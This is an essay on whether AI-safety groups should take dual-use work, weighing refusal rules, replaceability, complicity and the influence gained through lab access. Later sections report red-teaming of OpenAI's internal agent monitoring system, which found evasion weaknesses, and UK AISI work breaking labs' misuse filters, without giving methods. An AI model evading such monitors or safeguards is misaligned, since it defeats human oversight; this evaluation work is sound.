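| Hires and assignments | Apollo: nobody evaluates a company they have a stake in | Absolute ban | Still posted |
| Later jobs | OpenAI: cool-off periods for embedded assessors | Threshold in time | Introduced in November |

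### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

Hobbhahn expects organisations to drift from their mission through their reasoning under pressure, and a fixed rule protects them from this. If the detector group has already banned training on its detector, nobody has to judge the case for an exception in the month when the grant runs out. The group could still repeal the ban, but staff and donors would notice, whereas they might miss a committee approving one more contract.

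This protection also means giving up any good projects that the rule forbids, and a simple calculation shows when that is worthwhile. Suppose a group receives ten offers. Four would each do 6 units of good and six would each do 5 units of harm. A group that bans all such work scores zero. A committee that accepts every good offer and a fraction q of the bad ones scores 24 − 30q, so it does better than the ban unless it accepts more than 80% of the bad offers. If only one of the ten offers is good, the committee scores 6 − 45q, and the ban does better once the committee accepts more than about 13% of the bad ones.

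The same biased committee can therefore be better than a ban for one kind of work and worse for another. Fixed rules suit work that is nearly always harmful, such as training a model to be catastrophically dangerous. Even that ban can block useful research, because safety researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave on purpose to test whether their detectors catch it. The most dangerous version of that test might also be the most realistic. Contracts with labs vary more in whether they are harmful, so banning all of them is justified only on a more pessimistic view of the committee's judgment.

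Fixed rules are also easier to check. A journalist can ask METR whether it has accepted a donation from a lab employee and expect a yes or no, whereas nobody outside Apollo can tell whether the benefits of an experiment "clearly" outweighed the harms. But organisations then tend to write rules about whatever is easy to check, such as payments, and friendships mostly leave no records. METR has to turn down $500 from a junior engineer with no influence, even though the gift would fund a little more safety work at almost no risk, while the social ties that worry Gyges remain.

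People who join or fund an organisation also want to know what to expect. Anyone who joined MIRI in 2019 knew that they might have little published work to show a future employer. Case-by-case review makes an organisation much harder to predict. Goodfire, for instance, declined to rule out lab customers, so its recruits had to guess whom they might be working for.

But keeping a clear promise means turning down good offers, because breaking it would upset the people who relied on it. Barnes wrote that METR competes with the labs for staff, and that fundraising limited how many it could hire. Lab fees would have eased that limit. METR has since found other money. Its *Updates* report commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. An organisation with that much support can afford to keep a strict rule. The detector group has enough money for one more year, so the same rule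 might leave it with no staff to do any safety work.

### Testing the line on interpretability research

In April 2023 Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, another safety researcher, asked on LessWrong whether people should publish mechanistic interpretability research, which tries to work out the algorithms that a neural network has learned. They thought the answer depended on how much each piece of work helped alignment compared with capabilities. They recommended showing work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely.

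An example from 2022 shows how hard that sorting is. A paper by Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. The paper explained how existing models work and contained no recipe for a better one. By the end of the year, a team led from Stanford had used a test based on induction heads to find out why an alternative to the transformer, the standard type of language model, performed poorly. They used what they learned to design H3, which nearly matched transformers.

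A ban on publishing interpretability research would have kept the induction-heads paper from the Stanford team that made H3, and from all the safety researchers who built on it. A narrower ban, on publishing methods that improve a model, would have allowed that paper but stopped Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*. Case-by-case review would have stopped the induction-heads paper only if the reviewers had foreseen that engineers working on a different kind of model would turn it into a test. Withholding the paper might not have delayed H3 by much, since the team also used an older memory test that didn't come from interpretability.

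A ban based on what a method does is therefore easier to define than a ban on a whole research field, because reviewers can check whether a paper contains a way of training better models. But the narrower ban doesn't cover the risk that a clever reader will find a harmful use for an explanation, which reviewers can't check. Showing the work to a trusted group first gives people time to look for such uses. However, the group needs someone who knows how to build better models, and many people with that knowledge work at the labs.

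Apollo, which Hobbhahn runs, now follows a stricter version of the 2023 advice. Every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and staff have to justify lowering it. This makes Apollo less likely to release something dangerous by accident, but it also delays the sharing of harmless findings that would help other safety researchers.

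## The case for refusing dual-use work

People who defend strict refusal rules usually begin with an argument about time. For the detector group, which still has to answer the lab's offer of $3 million, it runs like this:

1. The work would make AI systems more capable.
2. The sooner AI becomes more capable, the greater the risk of catastrophe.
3. If the group refuses, AI will become more capable later than it otherwise would.
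4. The work's benefit to safety is too small to make up for the lost time.

If all four premises are true, the group should refuse. The first three premises are about speed. Premises 1 and 3 are separate claims, though they look alike. If the lab's own staff would build the same detector next month, the group's work would speed up AI, but refusing to do it would hardly slow AI down. Premise 4 depends on what the group would give up in adoption, access and influence, which is a large question of its own.

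### Does the work speed up AI?

Dual-use work advances capabilities by definition, so premise 1 is true of all of it, but some kinds advance them more than others. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the careers charity 80,000 Hours judges that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed up AI progress, including jobs in sales and fundraising. It thinks that training bigger models on more data contributes most. Fine-tuning a model after its main training contributes less, though it makes better products and so attracts investment. Jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk probably contribute least to progress, and a few may slow it down.

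The detector looks fairly harmless on that ranking because the lab would use it after the main training. But the ranking dates from 2024, and work on a trained model probably matters more now, since labs now pay well for reinforcement learning environments, which they also mostly use at that stage.

The post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* takes a harder line, advising engineers to refuse every frontier-lab job. It argues that if a lab can use its safety research to advance capabilities, it will, and gives RLHF and tests for dangerous abilities as examples. Labs probably would do this, but premise 1 doesn't distinguish between a project that speeds AI up by an hour and one that speeds it up by a year.

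### Is sooner more dangerous?

The usual argument for refusing dual-use work is that it speeds up AI progress, which leaves less time to make AI safe. 80,000 Hours finds this simple argument very powerful but lists exceptions, the most important of which is the "hardware overhang". If researchers slow down on algorithms while factories keep making chips, labs will have a stock of unused computing power when the research catches up, and can then move quickly through the last and most dangerous stage of development.

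A delay could backfire. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that safety researchers make 2 units of progress a week now and will make 5 a week once they can study nearly dangerous systems. Slowing algorithmic progress by a week gains them 2 units. But if labs then use spare chips to get through the final stage half a week faster, the researchers lose 2.5 units, for a net loss of 0.5.

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in the comments on his post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, asked how the supply of chips could grow independently of the companies that buy them. AI labs had been buying chips to the point of shortage, which encourages manufacturers to make more. If slower labs mean fewer chips, the loss at the end might be a tenth of a week instead of half a week. That is a loss of 0.5 units, and the delay still gains 1.5 units overall. The overhang argument also weakens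 as dangerous systems get closer. If today's systems are already close enough to dangerous ones to be worth studying, this week's safety work counts for 5 units, and the delay is worthwhile even with the half-week loss.

80,000 Hours also suggests that an unusually responsible company could reduce risk by moving faster, if its lead discouraged careless rivals from entering the field. Anthropic's leaders have relied on a similar argument. Ellen asked whether OpenAI's speed with ChatGPT had stopped Google from starting new AI projects, and it plainly hadn't. One case isn't conclusive, but anyone who uses the argument needs to name the responsible company and explain why its rivals would hold back.

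Premise 2 therefore seems true in most cases, though the overhang is a reason to count a week's delay as somewhat less than a full week.

### Would refusing slow it down?

The most common reply to the case for refusal is that someone else would do the work anyway. William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, explains the reasoning with Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turns the job down, the charity will hire someone who saves nine. Her taking the job therefore saves only one extra life a week. The same reasoning applies to harm. If a researcher would add ten units of capability progress a year and the next candidate would add nine, the researcher adds only one extra unit a year by joining.

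For a piece of work, a simple model of replaceability is

Added speed-up = a × f

Here a is how many weeks earlier the work arrives because this organisation does it, and f is the share of frontier progress that comes from the work. Suppose the lab's own engineers could build the detector in 13 weeks, and the detector would contribute 0.5% of the progress made in that time. If the group accepts, it speeds up AI by 13 × 0.005 = 0.065 weeks, or about 11 hours. The speedup then stops growing, because the lab would have had its own detector by then.

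| Invented case | a (weeks) | f | Added speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that the lab could build in three months | 13 | 0.5% | 11 hours |
| Detector that nobody else would build for two years | 104 | 0.5% | 3.6 days |
| Training method that others would find in three months | 13 | 5% | 4.6 days |
| Training method that nobody else would find for two years | 104 | 5% | 5.2 weeks |

The 11-hour figure holds only if the lab has engineers to spare. If they are all busy, the lab could leave the detector until someone is free in two years, in which case accepting the offer speeds AI up by 3.6 days. Or the lab could take engineers off another project that contributes 1% of frontier progress, which would also set that project back by 13 weeks. Refusing would then delay AI progress by 13 × (0.5% + 1%), or 0.195 weeks, about 33 hours. The lab would presumably choose the smaller delay, so in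 this example the shortage triples the effect of a refusal.

Scarcity matters just as much for a single job. 80,000 Hours thinks the replaceability argument is fairly weak, because a lab that makes someone an offer probably expects that person to do better work than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the labs can't find enough good people. Suppose someone would add ten units a year, and the lab would need six months to find the candidate who adds nine. Joining now adds five units in the first half of the year, when the post would otherwise be empty, and half a unit in the second. The total for the first year is 5.5 units, instead of the one unit it would be if the lab could fill the post immediately.

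Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, showed that even this calculation is incomplete, because the replacement also leaves a job, which someone else fills, and so on down a chain. Refusing deprives the frontier of most of the ten units if the second-choice candidate comes from a rival lab that can't replace them, but of very little if the chain soon passes out of AI into banks and games companies.

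One expert whom 80,000 Hours quotes roughly estimates how much a single researcher speeds up AI. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher is an increase of about 1/6,000. On that estimate, a year of work that nobody else would have done brings AI forward by about an hour and a half. A strong researcher at a frontier lab surely contributes more than the average conference author, and one who contributes fifty times as much would bring AI forward by about three days. The expert added that the argument doesn't apply to big labs or funders, and 80,000 Hours is wary of it even for individuals, because people can use it to justify unethical actions.

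These sums also treat each refusal as a separate event. Ellen argues that people should consider what would happen if a whole community refused, just as a protest works better when many people turn up. If 80,000 Hours stopped recommending lab jobs, some of the people next in the queue might refuse too, because they read the same advice, and this would raise *a* in the model. If the three outside teams that could build the detector all turn the lab down, the lab has to wait for a fourth team or free up its own engineers. Collective refusal could work when the skill is rare, but the detector group has no way of knowing how many others would follow its example.

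So Premise 3 is true in most cases, though the delay may be tiny. But replaceability also shrinks the safety benefit, as it did for RLHF, so a tiny delay doesn't by itself mean the detector group should accept the work.

### Ellen's case against safety jobs at the labs

Ellen thinks people should refuse safety jobs too. He argues in a post that a technical safety researcher who joins DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic can expect to do more harm than good. One reason he gives is that safety research feeds products and gives colleagues ideas for new capabilities, which he calls entanglement. He also thinks that safety methods can't catch up while other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the world.

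Another worry is that managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to other work. Ellen had heard third-hand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time on its Gemini models, but said he couldn't confirm it, so this is weak evidence.

The post's most distinctive argument is that a safety team can do harm by reassuring people. A serious-looking safety team helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. In the comments, Ellen distinguished how safe a system is from how safe people believe it is. If a team does little for actual safety but makes everyone feel better, the public will let the company keep building.

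The case for refusing dual-use work has to depend mostly on entanglement and reassurance. As one commenter noted, safety research is worth less if it can't keep up or if managers interrupt it, but that doesn't make it harmful. The reassurance argument, though, seems to imply that the labs should spend less on safety, which few people on either side want.

Derek Shiller, another commenter, asked whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Ellen replied that it depended on the work. He would welcome employees who narrowed what a model was for and who would use it, as engineers do in older industries. But he wanted the labs to leave safety jobs unfilled if they were nearly ceremonial, and to tell the public bluntly that they were scaling up recklessly, though he didn't expect them to.

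That admission weakens his case. If one good researcher turns the job down, the lab will hire someone else rather than make a public confession. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* made this argument and added that the replacement would probably be less skilled and less concerned about safety, but would reassure the public almost as well. Another reader doubted that investors and regulators could tell a strong safety team from a weak one. If they can't, a better researcher makes the lab safer without reassuring them much more.

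Shiller thought even a ceremonial job could be worth taking. Safety researchers inside a lab can track what it is doing and use that knowledge later. He also expected capabilities researchers to take the risks more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried. Employees can leave a paper trail or blow the whistle, and they are already in place if the company's politics change.

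The LessWrong commenter even recommended capabilities jobs. Beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a worried engineer pulls colleagues towards caution, and they may find an engineer harder to dismiss than someone whose whole job is safety. But 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues may instead lead new recruits to take the risks less seriously, and it advises recruits to keep friends outside the company and be ready to quit.

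Ellen said that whistleblowing was the crux for him. If employees exposed malpractice, he would have some hope that their presence at the labs did more good than harm, but in February 2024 he didn't know of any who had. The LessWrong commenter answered that there was nothing to expose yet, since everyone knew what the labs were trying to build. Ellen wanted staff to reveal present harms without waiting for evidence of an extinction risk. For example, he wanted them to expose the use of copyrighted data without permission so that publishers could sue.

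*Several promising software engineers have asked me* raises practical doubts about joining a lab to become a whistleblower. Labs can restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff, so a new recruit may never see anything worth reporting. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, because afterwards the company will keep them away from sensitive work. And evidence that alarms an expert may mean nothing to a politician. These are good reasons for a junior engineer not to take a lab job just to raise the alarm, but they apply much less to a senior researcher who already works at a lab.

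Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that lab work could be the best career step for some readers, even outside safety. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president. But the charity did make some changes in response to the exchange. Conor Barnes wrote that it had removed a prompt-engineering job that Ellen objected to, and had restored missing links from its lab listings to its article about whether to work at a lab.

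### George and the weapons laboratory

Someone could accept that refusing would change nothing and still refuse. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of this position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he spent much of his career trying to stop moral theories from cutting people off from their deepest values.

In a 1973 essay Williams imagined George, a newly qualified chemist who can't find work and has a family to support. A laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. George strongly opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist who will push the research further. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much well-being they produce, would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly.

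George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. Williams objected that utilitarianism asks him to treat that commitment as one preference among many, to be dropped whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best outcome. Williams also thought people have a special responsibility for their own actions, distinct from their responsibility for what they could have prevented others from doing. On this view, the rival chemist bears most of the responsibility for any work the rival does in the job.

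Suppose a safety researcher has argued for ten years that the labs should slow down, and one of them offers her a job training larger models. If she declines, it will go to someone who thinks the risks are nonsense. On Williams's view, she has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on who would replace her. 80,000 Hours similarly sees a strong common-sense case against people doing a job they believe would be harmful overall, even if somebody else would do it.

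The comparison with George is limited because his laboratory makes weapons, whereas most people who train larger models hope to make something useful. Integrity also requires different things of different people. A researcher who has never objected to capabilities research, and only wants it to go well, breaks no commitment by joining in. The detector group's twelve members may each have different commitments, so integrity might justify one of them in leaving the project without justifying a rule for all of them.

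Williams did not think that integrity should always come first, either. In a companion case, an army captain is about to shoot twenty prisoners but will spare nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams wrote that the utilitarian was probably right about Jim. MacAskill explains that Williams objected to how obvious utilitarianism makes the answer seem. If nineteen lives can outweigh a deep commitment not to kill, a good enough chance of preventing an AI catastrophe could presumably outweigh a commitment not to train larger models. But it is hard to know whether the job offers such a chance, and Jim had far better evidence about what his choice would achieve than any job applicant will.

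### Degrees of complicity

George either takes the job or doesn't, but most people in AI safety are involved with the labs to some degree. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin analysed such involvement with aid workers in mind. In a 2017 summary of their book *On complicity and compromise*, they define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. An aid agency that feeds starving people may also have to feed a warlord's soldiers, which makes it complicit in the wrongs the soldiers commit.

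In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) grade contributions to wrongdoing by how likely the wrong is to depend on the contribution, which they call centrality, and by how many steps separate the two. They also consider whether anyone can stop what the contribution has set going, who made the plan, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. In one of their examples, which is close to AI research, a scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb and another who does a technical job on it purely for pay are both complicit, though their roles are very different.

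If building ever more capable AI is wrong, the scales would separate two people like this:

| Factor | Researcher who plans the next large model | Detector group that lets the lab train on its tool |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | Moderate, since others could lead the work | Low, since the lab could build its own |
| Steps before the harm | Few | More |
| Reversibility | Low once the lab has the model and the know-how | Higher, since the lab could stop using the detector |
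| Role in the plan | Makes it | Follows it |
| Shared purpose | Usually strong | Weak |

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula for blame:

Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × P)

R is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on whether they act voluntarily and knowingly. B is how bad the main wrong is, C is the size of the contribution and P is the shared purpose. Suppose that B is 10 and everyone acts voluntarily and knowingly, so R is 1. A research leader with a C of 0.3 and a P of 2 has a blame score of 5, while the detector group, with a C of 0.05 and a P of 0, has a score of 0.5. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an R of zero and so bears no blame. The numbers have no natural unit, and *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a generally admiring review, calls the framework "a bit clunky". The framework does at least show why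 a salesperson, a safety researcher and the head of a training project shouldn't all get the same verdict.

On this account, replaceability reduces complicity without removing it. Corey Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, gives the example of a measure that needs three votes and gets four. Each voter helped to pass it, even though no single vote made the difference. He applies this to a shopper at a huge retailer who buys a dress made by child slaves. The retailer would keep stocking the dresses as long as ten thousand people bought them, and a million do. Her purchase changes nothing, but it is still a contribution. By the same reasoning, an engineer who joins a team of five hundred is complicit in what the team builds, even if the other 499 would have built it anyway.

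Katz concedes that such a contribution may be too small to make the purchase wrong, all things considered. Lepora and Goodin similarly think that a complicit person has "a case to answer", but that taking part may still be "the best thing to do in a bad situation". They insist that someone who contributes to a wrong for good reasons should admit to choosing a lesser evil, and shouldn't claim that pure intentions make the contribution innocent.

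A safety researcher offered a capabilities role would therefore have to say, preferably before starting, what good the job would do and why that good would justify their contribution. Lepora and Goodin hope that this habit will help people notice their complicity before leaving becomes difficult. The habit would also offer modest protection against mission drift.

The complicity argument applies only if the labs are doing something wrong, which many of their staff would deny. The main reason for calling frontier development wrong is that it exposes everyone to a risk of catastrophe. The argument does not need premise 3, but it still depends heavily on premise 2.

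### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have an answer to both George and the complicity argument. MacAskill imagines Sophie working for an oil company to give away much of her salary. If her replacement would have caused at least as much pollution, her choice leaves nobody worse off and benefits the people her donations help. Even the people the company harms would want her to take the job.

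MacAskill also uses two historical cases. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than someone else would have, and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity than he would have by refusing. A climate campaigner who opposes oil companies only because they damage the climate should change her mind about working for one if the job would let her reduce the damage. On this view, integrity requires different things of a safety researcher depending on whether she objects to capabilities research itself or only to the catastrophe it might cause.

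This is a strong reply to anyone whose objection is about results. But the claim that nobody is worse off holds only if the recruit does no more harm than the replacement would have done. Labs try to hire the best candidate, and where skilled people are scarce, the post might otherwise stay empty for months. Schindler could run a factory badly on purpose, but a researcher who did the same at a lab would be deceiving colleagues and probably wouldn't keep the job for long. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* grants that a recruit might not outperform the alternative, but its author wouldn't want humanity's future to "depend on my not being too good at my job".

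MacAskill accepts that it is sometimes permissible to do more harm than one's replacement would, provided the harm is an unintended side effect and the benefit is much greater. He doesn't think it right, for example, to kill 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101 others. Sophie could cite the money she gave away as the benefit, while a safety researcher in a capabilities role would have to cite better safeguards, or decisions the lab made differently because she was there.

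## What refusal costs in adoption, access and influence

Refusing dual-use work makes sense only if its benefit to safety is too small to make up for the lost time. The detector group has a rough idea of the lost time, which could be as little as 11 hours, but not of what it would give up by turning the lab down. An organisation that refuses may lose some of its adoption, access or influence without losing all three. METR, for example, refuses the labs' money and still works inside them.

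### Adoption and the alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance that comes from making a model safer. If a chatbot costs $100 million to build and run, and a safer one with the same abilities costs $110 million, the tax is 10%. The tax can also take the form of delays, or of harmless requests that the safer model refuses. Labs compete for customers, so they are more likely to adopt a method with a low tax, and even more likely to adopt one that improves the product. A group that drops every method with a commercial use is therefore left with the methods that labs have the least reason to adopt.

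RLHF had a very low tax. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that OpenAI used shortly before ChatGPT. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work, and adding RLHF to a model of the same size took another 60, or less than 2%. People preferred answers from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF made the models worse at certain tests of reading and translation, but mixing some of the original training text back in recovered much of the lost performance.

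RLHF was bound to spread because it was so cheap and had such an effect on users. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits Christiano with inventing it at OpenAI. Christiano also helped to develop debate there, and he published papers on RLHF in 2017 and debate in 2018. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in 2022, with RLHF and not with debate. Mission purity can't explain the difference, since OpenAI had no objection to either method. Debate needed much stronger models than Christiano had expected, and it offered a company little in the meantime.

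MIRI's research is the usual example of safety work that labs never took up, but MIRI's secrecy probably made little difference, because its earlier open work didn't spread either. Two years before MIRI adopted its publication rule, its researchers openly released *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which describes a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and it had no obvious application to the neural networks that labs were building.

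Mission purity may have influenced MIRI earlier, when it chose what to study. Researchers who don't want to help build AI have a reason to avoid studying the systems that builders use, which makes their results less likely to apply to those systems. It is hard to say how much this affected MIRI, which also had technical reasons for working on theory.

Labs do sometimes adopt safety measures that make their models substantially more expensive to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Anthropic began using filters of this kind with one of its main models a few months later, though hardly any customer would pay extra for them. However, Anthropic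 designed the filters itself and had already promised such safeguards in its safety policy, so this is weaker evidence that a lab would accept safeguards with similar drawbacks from outsiders.

The detector group could perhaps get its method adopted without letting the lab train on it. Goodfire's probes were cheap to run, so a detector built the same way would add little to the cost of each answer. The lab could also advertise that its model invents fewer facts. It wouldn't be absurd for the group to ask for a monitoring-only contract, though the contract might be worth less than $3 million to the lab.

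### METR inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Labs can give access to whichever outsiders are most useful or least troublesome, which puts organisations with strict principles at a disadvantage. Yet METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access, and its work in 2026 was more in-depth than most earlier work by outsiders.

METR's longest stay was at Anthropic, where it studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They saw figures on training, computing power and staff numbers, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a model that didn't yet exist. Anthropic could decline individual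 requests. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked to use the unreleased models nor was given them to use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it. METR could publish that conclusion freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to the opening notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) particularly regretted the loss of the analysis of bottlenecks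 that might stop the acceleration.

Anthropic said it redacted the details because they "could accelerate other AI developers". It had said earlier that some of its safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. MIRI and Conjecture also cited acceleration as a reason to keep their research private, and believers in mission purity should take that argument seriously. But the argument also serves Anthropic's competitive interests, and outsiders cannot tell which consideration decided a particular redaction.

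Readers can see some of what METR gained from access. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump in capability with the pace otherwise unchanged, but that the internal models' scores rule this out. Adding recent models raised one estimate of the acceleration modestly, from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Most of the evidence METR thought more important is hidden, so readers have to take its value on trust.

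Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's public report in August described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a figure of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

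METR published that review on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic announced, in an amended securities filing, that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests METR had some influence. But Anthropic said it based this judgement on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, and it may already have been preparing the announcement.

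METR's access to OpenAI was shorter and narrower. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in July and August testing the system that watches OpenAI's own AI agents for misbehaviour. They could read OpenAI's code and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found weaknesses in how much of the agents' activity the system covered and in how well it resisted evasion. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a shorter account, from which OpenAI removed some technical details.

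It's reasonable not to publish instructions for evading a monitor, but it's harder to tell whether the review made anything safer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it had in use, but the evaluators haven't checked. OpenAI's staff had also spotted at least one of the problems before the review began, so the evaluators can't take credit for every fix. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic found several new vulnerabilities, and METR (2026) reported in March that some but not all had been patched.

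OpenAI also controlled how much METR saw after the Hugging Face break-in. It first planned for METR to spend two days on its premises. METR found the data too limited, and OpenAI invited it back twice to see more and run further experiments. An outsider without OpenAI's goodwill would have had to either publish based on those two days alone or not publish.

METR still criticises its hosts. In May 2026 it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Three months later Anthropic let METR in for the longer study. METR's admission that it sometimes leaves out weaker unflattering claims is still a concern, but Anthropic's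 decision to let it in after that review suggests the lab wasn't looking only for praise.

Even an honest evaluator can't fully replace public evidence. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) in a personal capacity. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, because the science is too young and labs don't yet make standard claims that an auditor could check. A second team can't repeat METR's analysis of redacted data or find mistakes in it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full version and backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion of a subpoena, which wouldn't depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

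METR's refusal of lab money doesn't seem to have reduced its access much, and may even have helped. Anthropic and other labs signed a White House accord in September 2026 pledging to work with independent evaluators, and an evaluator on a lab's payroll would have been less use to them. But METR does accept some dual-use work. If better monitoring lets OpenAI trust its agents with more of its research, METR's review helped OpenAI go faster. A group that refused even this kind of work would have much less to offer a lab in return for access, and no organisation that strict has had comparable access.

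### What the UK AI Security Institute gets labs to fix

The UK AI Security Institute can't order labs to make changes, so it gets them to fix weaknesses mainly by breaking their safeguards and showing them how it did so. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) says the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led to engineering changes. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) says one general method of getting past Anthropic's filters led the company to redesign part of the system instead of just blocking that method.

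Both accounts come from the companies, which have an interest in appearing responsive. The fixes are still plausible, because they are a small burden on a lab compared with the embarrassment of a chatbot that explains how to make anthrax. This suggests that outsiders can achieve a lot where the alignment tax is low. The institute has shown much less influence over larger decisions, such as how fast to train the next model.

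### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The main argument for having safety people inside a company is that they can influence those larger decisions. Managers hear from their own staff every day, and an employee can object to a plan before the company has spent money on it, while an outsider usually learns of it afterwards.

Joe Carlsmith, whose toy model of safety progress came up earlier, left the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for Anthropic in November 2025. He explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the document that describes how Claude should behave. He joined despite putting the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more and thinking that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He also wanted the world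 to prevent any private company from imposing such a risk on everyone.

Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic depended on the specific job. Somebody there was going to decide what Claude should value, whatever he thought of the company, and he had spent years on the relevant philosophy. The work probably has a modest side effect on capabilities, because a better-behaved model is easier to sell, but it is very different from planning a larger training run. One can accept his argument and still think that most jobs at the labs are harmful.

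One reader of the post asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity in Anthropic. The reader argued that someone who helps judge whether Claude's character is good enough shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by finding that it isn't. Carlsmith had written that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares fall, but he recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". He was candid about the risk, but his plan isn't a safeguard against it. The objection has since grown stronger, because Anthropic's stock-market listing has made its staff's shares easier to sell and worth far more. He could have answered it better by declining the equity.

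Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that AI could very soon escape human control and that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk a good deal if it "rises to the occasion". The committee can delay a model's release over safety concerns, which gives him more definite influence than most employees have.

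Christiano's statement can also support the other side. OpenAI has employed worried people since its early days, including him, and he still judged that it wasn't on track. It might have been worse without them, and nobody can observe that alternative. But anyone who defends taking a lab job for its influence should be able to name a decision that went differently because of someone in a similar job. Christiano asks the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and it's fair to judge his own decision the same way.

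### Shlegeris's case for working as a moderate

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, tries to influence labs without joining one. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025), he contrasts "radicals", such as MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI, who want burdensome restrictions on AI development, with "moderates" like himself. He looks for measures that a lab would take even if it were willing to give up very little for safety, and for ways to get it to give up slightly more. He takes the alignment tax a lab will tolerate as more or less given and tries to achieve as much safety as possible within it.

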